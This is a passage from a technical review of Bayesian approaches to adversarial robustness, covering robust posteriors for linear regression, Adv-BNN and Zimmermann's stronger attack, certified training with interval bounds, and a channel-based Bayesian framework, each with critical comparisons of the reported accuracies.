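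The last column is the closest to such a control, because the mean of an ordinary posterior with a Gaussian prior is the ridge estimate, and a narrower prior means a larger ridge penalty. Narrowing the prior improves the ordinary posterior's worst-case score on six of the seven datasets. On five of them, it gives more than half of the robust posterior's gain, and on Auto MPG nearly all of it. California Housing is the main exception, with about a third. The narrow prior sometimes raises the clean loss more than the robust posterior does, but 1/100 is an arbitrary choice, and a fair test would tune the ridge penalty for each dataset.

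When both posteriors have a variance of 1/100, the robust posterior scores worse than the other on clean data for all seven datasets. Its worst-case score is also worse on two of them, Air Foil and Auto MPG, although the table's caption describes it as "consistently more robust". A variance of 1/9 gives the same pattern as 1/d.

The amount of shrinkage explains most of this. The ridge part of the robust loss adds nδ²‖θ‖² for n training examples, which is about 29‖θ‖² for Abalone but only 3‖θ‖² for Auto MPG, a much smaller dataset. A prior variance of 1/100 adds 100‖θ‖² in either case, so the robust loss adds little further shrinkage on a small dataset. Blaas and Roberts likewise found that narrow priors made BNNs more robust.

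These worst-case scores come from the exact formula, so no stronger attack can raise them. Each score is an average over weights drawn from the posterior, with the worst perturbation found separately for each draw. Because the robust loss is convex in θ, the worst-case loss of the averaged prediction is at most this average.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the loss of both posteriors on new data. Upper bounds can't show that one posterior is better than the other, and the bounds for worst-case loss require a narrow prior. With standardized features and a noise variance of 1, the prior variance must be below about 1/(2d). The main comparison uses 1/d, so the worst-case bounds don't cover it.

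### Adv-BNN and a stronger attack

For neural networks, no formula gives the worst perturbation, so training has to rely on an attack. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018; not the Liu cited earlier) fits a BNN with VI. Each update first searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss averaged over the posterior. It then adjusts the means and spreads of the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The method scales this penalty down when it would otherwise be too strong, so the result is only loosely a posterior.

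"Adv-BNN: Improved Adversarial Defense through Robust Bayesian Neural Network" found that an ordinary Bayesian neural network (BNN) was no more robust than an ordinary network, but adversarial training seemed to help the BNN much more. With a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035, the adversarially trained BNN (Adv-BNN) had 79.7% clean accuracy and 45.4% accuracy under PGD attack, while the adversarially trained point-estimate network had 80.3% and 31.1%. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 0.01, Adv-BNN had 47.3% clean accuracy and 39.3% under PGD, while the point-estimate network had 48.7% and 23.0%. If these figures are right, Adv-BNN gains 14 to 16 points of robust accuracy and loses about one point of clean accuracy.

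The PGD attack in these tests drew one new set of weights at every step. Liu and colleagues argued that the randomness would cancel over many steps, and they found that even 1,000 steps hardly changed the result. But one network's gradient can be a poor predictor of the others' gradients. If it has the right sign at some pixel only 55% of the time, and the noise is roughly normal, averaging the gradients of 100 networks before taking the sign would raise that to about 90%.

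Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs in ten classes, using a stronger attack that averages gradients over several draws of the network's weights at each step. Averaging doesn't change the attack on a point-estimate network, because its weights are fixed. Zimmermann also retuned the point-estimate network and trained a second Adv-BNN against the stronger attack.

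| Network on STL-10 | Clean | Single-draw attack, 0.035 | Averaged gradients, 0.035 | Averaged gradients, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, Liu and colleagues | 63.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Point estimate, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the stronger attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Zimmermann concludes that there is no strong evidence for a Bayesian advantage. Adv-BNN is six points more accurate on clean images than the retuned network, with almost the same robust accuracy at the smaller budget, a difference that robust accuracy alone doesn't show. But the original point-estimate network is even more accurate on clean images than Adv-BNN and only a little less robust. A point-estimate network halfway between the original and retuned ones would probably come close to Adv-BNN on both measures.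 Adv-BNN is about two points above a straight line between those two networks at the smaller budget, and on the line at the larger one. That lead is too small to rely on, because the results come from one run of each network and two different sets of attack settings.

Zimmermann's attack is also weaker than it could be, because it averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses. This is the first of the three faults that Feng and colleagues later found in other tests. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might lower the Bayesian figures further. Zimmermann did not retest CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet subset, because of problems in the published code, so the larger gains reported there were measured only with the single-draw attack.

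### Certificates for the averaged prediction

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, avoid depending on an attack. For each training image and each setting of the weights, they combine two probabilities of the right class:

robust likelihood = λ · (probability on the unaltered image) + (1 − λ) · (lowest probability within the budget)

In the main experiments λ is 0.25. The paper calls this likelihood a well-defined probability, but the lowest probabilities of the different classes don't add up to 1. If a network gives "cat" between 50% and 80% within the budget, the lowest values for "cat" and "not cat" are 50% and 20%, which add up to only 70%. The robust posterior for linear regression isn't built from a normalized likelihood either. Both are better described as generalized Bayesian methods, in which a chosen loss replaces the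 likelihood.

Nobody can compute the lowest probability exactly for a network of realistic size, so Wicker and colleagues use interval bound propagation to compute a lower bound on it. The method starts with the range of each pixel and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit has weights 1 and −2 and its inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], its value lies in [−0.2, 0.4]. The ranges are often too wide, because there may be no single perturbation that pushes every unit to its limit at once.

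After training, the same method can certify the averaged prediction. For each network drawn from the posterior, it computes a lower bound on the probability of the right class and an upper bound on the probability of every other class. If the average lower bound for the right class is above the average upper bound for every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the BNN's answer, even if some of the individual networks are not robust. For example, if three networks have lower bounds of 70%, 60% and 20% for the right class and upper bounds of 30%, 40% and 75% for the strongest competing class, the averages are 50% and 48%. The image is certified, although the third network may misclassify a perturbed version of it. The certificate holds for a fixed set of draws. If the BNN draws new weights for every prediction, the certificate holds only with a certain probability.

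The best certified accuracies were 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, both with a budget of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255. These are lower bounds on robust accuracy, which makes them far more reliable than the accuracies under attack reported for Adv-BNN. But the budgets were small, at a third of the customary size for MNIST and an eighth for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 60%, far below that of the ResNet-18 BNNs that Feng and colleagues tested. Much of that difference must come from Wicker and colleagues' small network, which had two convolutional layers.

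Wicker and colleagues compared three ways of training the same BNN on MNIST. With ordinary training, HMC resisted PGD best, but certified accuracy was zero for every inference method. When they used PGD to approximate the lowest probability during training, accuracy under PGD rose to around 80%, but certified accuracy was still zero. Training with interval bounds gave similar clean accuracy and similar accuracy under PGD, and it also raised certified accuracy above zero. A certified accuracy of zero doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, because the bounds may be too loose. But they warned that another attack might defeat the HMC network, and Feng and colleagues later defeated similar networks with corrected attacks.

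The weight λ controls how much clean accuracy counts during training. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of one VI method on MNIST by about 50 percentage points. Wicker and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best certified results for point-estimate networks at the time. The experiments show that a BNN can be certifiably robust, but they don't show that the averaging helped, because they did not include a point-estimate network trained with the same bounds and architecture.

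### Attacked data alone or mixed with clean data

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, replace the single worst perturbation with a probability distribution over attacked inputs, which they call a channel. In their training method, the likelihood of a label is its average probability over the attacked versions x′ of the image x:

p(y | x, θ) = average over x′ of p(y | x′, θ)

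The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst perturbation and the posterior is concentrated on one set of weights. Performing well on average over attacks is a weaker requirement than performing well against the worst one, so the method does not guarantee robust accuracy.

They tested the idea on MNIST with convolutional Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), fitted by variational inference, and an ℓ2 attack budget of 2. One channel attacks each image with a single gradient step and adds Gaussian noise. Another is a separate network that learns to generate attacks. For each channel, they trained one BNN on attacked images alone and one on batches that were half clean and half attacked.

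| Training | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| One-step attack with noise, attacked images only | 84% | 72% | 58% |
| One-step attack with noise, half clean | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Learned attack, attacked images only | 59% | 54% | 47% |
| Learned attack, half clean | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| One-step attack without noise, half clean | 87% | 44% | 14% |

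Adding clean images to the training data improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With the noisy one-step attack, clean accuracy rose by 12 points and accuracy under PGD by 9. So robustness did not cause the poor clean accuracy of the BNNs trained only on attacked images. They had probably learned to recognize the digits badly, which lowers both measures.

The half-clean BNNs also match the undefended BNN's clean accuracy, but this is weak evidence that robustness needn't reduce accuracy. The undefended BNN's 96% is low for MNIST, where Zhang and colleagues got over 99% with and without TRADES. The probabilities also got worse, with the negative log-likelihood on clean images rising from 0.12 for the undefended BNN to 0.22 for the mixture of attacks and 0.37 for the half-clean BNN with the noisy one-step attack. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss, but it matters because reliable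 probabilities are a main reason for using a Bayesian model.

Arce and colleagues credit the randomness of the channel for the large lead over their version of standard adversarial training (the last row of the table). That version takes only one attack step, so it is a poor substitute for the usual method. The experiment compares ways of attacking during training, and because every model is a BNN, it gives no evidence that a BNN gains more from these attacks than a point-estimate network would.

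The accuracies under attack are also less certain than the certificates of Wicker and colleagues. The main text does not specify whether PGD follows the gradient of the averaged prediction, and it lists no gradient-free attack. It includes PGD+, Feng and colleagues' attack on uncertainty, but every BNN in the table did better under PGD+ than under PGD. The undefended BNN scored 53% under PGD+, so the PGD+ results are weak evidence of robust accuracy here.

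Two further defences try to undo the attack at test time, without changing how the BNN is trained. They weight each training image by how likely the channel is to have turned it into the image received, then average the BNN's predictions for the training images using these weights. If the channel is Gaussian noise, this is a soft version of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The better of the two was less accurate on clean images than the BNN trained on a mixture of attacks (89% compared with 97%), but more accurate under PGD (81% compared with 70%).
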